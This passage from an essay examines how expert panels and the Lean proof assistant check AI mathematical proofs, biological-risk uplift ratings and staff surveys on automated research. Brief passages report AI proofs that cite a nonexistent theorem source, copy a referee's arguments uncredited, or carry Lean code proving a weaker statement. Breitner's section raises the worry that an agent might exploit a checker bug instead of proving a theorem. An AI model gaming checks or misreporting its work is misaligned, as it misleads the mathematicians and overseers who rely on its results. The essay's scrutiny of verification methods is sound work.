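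Developers could test which of these is happening by having experts from outside the original panel answer some of the same questions. Questions where the two groups disagree are informative if further checking shows which group was right. If assisted judges side with the original panel on questions it got wrong, the assistance is spreading the panel's mistakes.

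## Proofs and safety judgements that few people can check

In some fields, developers can find few outside experts to recheck a panel's answers. Perhaps a dozen people in the world can follow the proof of a new theorem in a narrow branch of mathematics. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and secrecy shrinks that pool further. Mathematicians can now leave much of the checking to a computer, but safety assessors still depend on small panels.

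### A quick calculation or nine mathematicians

The Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a particular determinant calculated from a map's derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo the first. One map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute the conjecture, and anyone with algebra software can check such an example. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an AI model found one on a Sunday in July 2026 and that people had verified it by the next morning.

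In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The proof took much more checking because it concerns ever larger sets of points and no single calculation settles it. Nine outside mathematicians verified it and wrote a companion paper. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the checkers included Thomas Bloom, who had documented errors in failed AI claims the previous October. Because he has rejected such claims before, his approval is better evidence than approval from a reviewer who never has.

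### What First Proof's referees found

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. In the first batch, in February 2026, leading models confidently wrote proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable.

The second batch had formal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Each problem's authors suggested referees, and three agreed to serve per problem. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could ask each other mathematical questions but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board combined the reports into one decision.

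If a referee found an error, the organisers asked whether a mathematician in the field could certainly fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the solution counted as needing only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution.

The failures show why referees had to be specialists. The AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. One solution stated a theorem nearly identical to the one it was supposed to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. Another, on random processes, used a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. All three referees rejected this solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake.

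Having experts check a proof now costs far more than having a model write one. First Proof (2026) reports that in October GPT-6 Astra attempted the ten problems of the third batch for $36 in total. In June, thirty referees spent two days on 78 to 117 reports, or roughly half to three quarters of a referee's day per report. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). At the same pace, two reports on each paper would take 740 to 1,110 working days, and few mathematicians could referee papers in more than a handful of the fields they cover.

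In the third batch, a wrong answer could score below zero, which discouraged submissions that would waste referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system built mainly on OpenAI's models, solved nine.

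First Proof also tried to limit conflicts of interest. In the second batch, the people who contributed problems agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. The foundation accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and spends some of the money on referees' research, but none on paying its editors. Referees with no stake at all are hard to find in a small field. One referee was shocked that a solution closely copied the arguments in his own paper without mentioning it, and he was probably the person best able to notice.

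### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier results and the rules of logic. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone writes the numbers as 2k and 2m, then shows that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). The program's kernel, a small core that the rest of the program relies on, accepts the last step only if it has a proof of the rule for taking out a common factor.

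Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People used to translate proofs by hand into a form that a proof assistant can check. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

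Nobody has to trust a referee on each step of such a proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version stated for all "natural numbers" is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

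A mistake that makes a theorem false would be noticed, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally describes no objects, any claim about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand what the code proves, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have done so carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists. If Axiom had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably have been incomplete, and the theorem would have been false and so impossible to prove.

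Lean code sometimes proves a different theorem from the main one in the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that this code did, but a reader who saw only that the paper had passed a Lean check could easily have assumed that the check covered the main theorem.

A correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is right, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's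 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version needs five, so Lean verified a weaker result than the paper states. Lean's check of the final theorem is still valid, but mathematicians who want to reuse the written lemma have to check it themselves.

### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

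The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at thirty pages a day would take about 23 years.

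A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what the Riemann hypothesis says? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
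| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

People had to judge only the first question, and the communities had an advantage there because Mathlib already contained the formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so the people who wrote it had no reason to make this particular proof easier. A change to a definition that the statement depends on could still have altered its meaning. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies.

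Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model that helped write the proof. That would have been a weakness if everyone had relied on him, but dozens of other people could repeat the checks on their own machines.

A bug in the kernel could also let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models got better at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. The remedy is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since these are less likely to share a mistake. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

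Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof. His objection is a good reason to want a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis but a weak reason to doubt the theorem. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checkers, whereas a specialist who trusts a colleague's referee report usually can't repeat the colleague's reasoning.

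### Specialists on biological risk

No program can check whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, and building one to find out would be unethical. Specialists may instead question the model for hours and rate how useful its answers would be to an attacker, or grade plans that other people have written with its help.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial of the second kind. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet access, and another also had Claude without its usual safeguards. Experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the plans written with Claude scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was risky enough for its policy to require stronger protections, so it released the model with them.

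The grades depend on what the specialists think stops an attacker. Specialists who believe the main obstacle is finding information will worry more about a fluent, complete plan than those who believe it is skill at the laboratory bench.

### Staff surveys on automated research

Developers also want to know when a model can do an AI researcher's job, because it could then speed up the development of its successors. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether its models can do that job.

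| Model | Staff surveyed | Answers | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | None thought that three months of better tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher | The model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, a judgement based mainly on the survey |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | One thought it already was such a replacement, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance within three months | The model had not crossed the threshold, a judgement based mainly on daily use by staff |

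Anthropic relied on the first survey because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests. Although the staff surveyed answered unanimously, their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100.

Sixteen people is a small sample for such a decision. If one in ten of the company's researchers would have answered yes, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 19 per cent of the time.

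In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected fewer positive answers if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, since "drop-in replacement" is a vague phrase. But if a company follows up only with people who say yes, it will correct mistaken yes answers and leave mistaken no answers in place. It would be better to clarify the question for everyone beforehand, or to publish the answers from before and after the conversation.

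### Insiders, outsiders and the size of the panel

Employees are useful on these panels because they may have used an unreleased model for weeks, while an outsider gets a few days. But an answer that triggers costly precautions could delay their company's product, and many of them own shares in the company. They may also overrate a model because they work among enthusiasts.

Outside contractors have less at stake in one release, but they may hope for more work from the same developer. Specialists with security clearances can discuss dangerous details, but the same programmes may have taught many of them which steps in making a weapon are hard, so they may share the same mistakes.

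Who employs the reviewers of a mathematical proof matters less once the proof is written in Lean. Anthropic reported that when Claude improved a long-standing result about the zeta function, two of the company's own mathematicians validated the paper. Their approval alone would be weak evidence, but Claude also produced a formal proof that outsiders could run. Outsiders can't check a biologist's rating this way, so it matters much more who the biologist is.

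Developers can defend small panels on grounds of safety, secrecy and speed. Each extra person who reads a detailed answer about a pathogen could leak or misuse it. Outsiders who test an unreleased model may learn commercial secrets, and a thorough review might take longer than the time between releases.

These are strong reasons to limit who reads the biological transcripts, but weaker reasons to keep the conclusions private. A developer could let a second panel, chosen by someone else, read the same material in a secure room. The developer could then publish how many specialists disagreed with the decision and why, with the dangerous details removed. The count matters because a 5–4 split and a unanimous verdict can lead to the same release but deserve different levels of trust.

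The hazard argument barely applies to staff surveys, because knowing whether a model can do a junior researcher's job isn't dangerous. Two hundred employees could each answer an anonymous questionnaire in ten minutes, or about 33 hours of work in total. Many would know the model less well than 16 heavy users do, so the developer should report the heavy users' answers separately. But if one in ten of the staff thought the threshold had been crossed, a survey of that size would almost certainly reveal it.

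### Finding mistakes afterwards

Mathematicians can correct a wrong verdict years later because the proof is still there to read. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones within four days of OpenAI's October release. An expert reader had Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before it appeared online on 20 November. Within about eight hours of its appearance, several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

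AI reviewers can also look for errors in older work. Tim Gehrunger, who leads the ProofCouncil team, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that about 6 per cent of 656 mathematics papers posted before August 2026 had an error serious enough that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, two had such an error (1.5 per cent). One likely reason for the drop is that more authors now run their drafts through a model before posting.

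Experience may not reveal a mistaken safety judgement. Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance that someone causes a disaster with a model's help at 0.01 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent. A year without a disaster is almost equally likely in both cases, and it would take about 300 such years to reject the higher figure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A disaster would expose the panel's mistake, but only after the harm had occurred. If the panel is too cautious instead, the developer restricts the model and never learns whether the restriction was necessary.

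Some safety judgements can be tested sooner. Anthropic asked respondents whether a model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on better tools. A company that did that work could then give the model a junior researcher's assignments and compare the results with each respondent's prediction.
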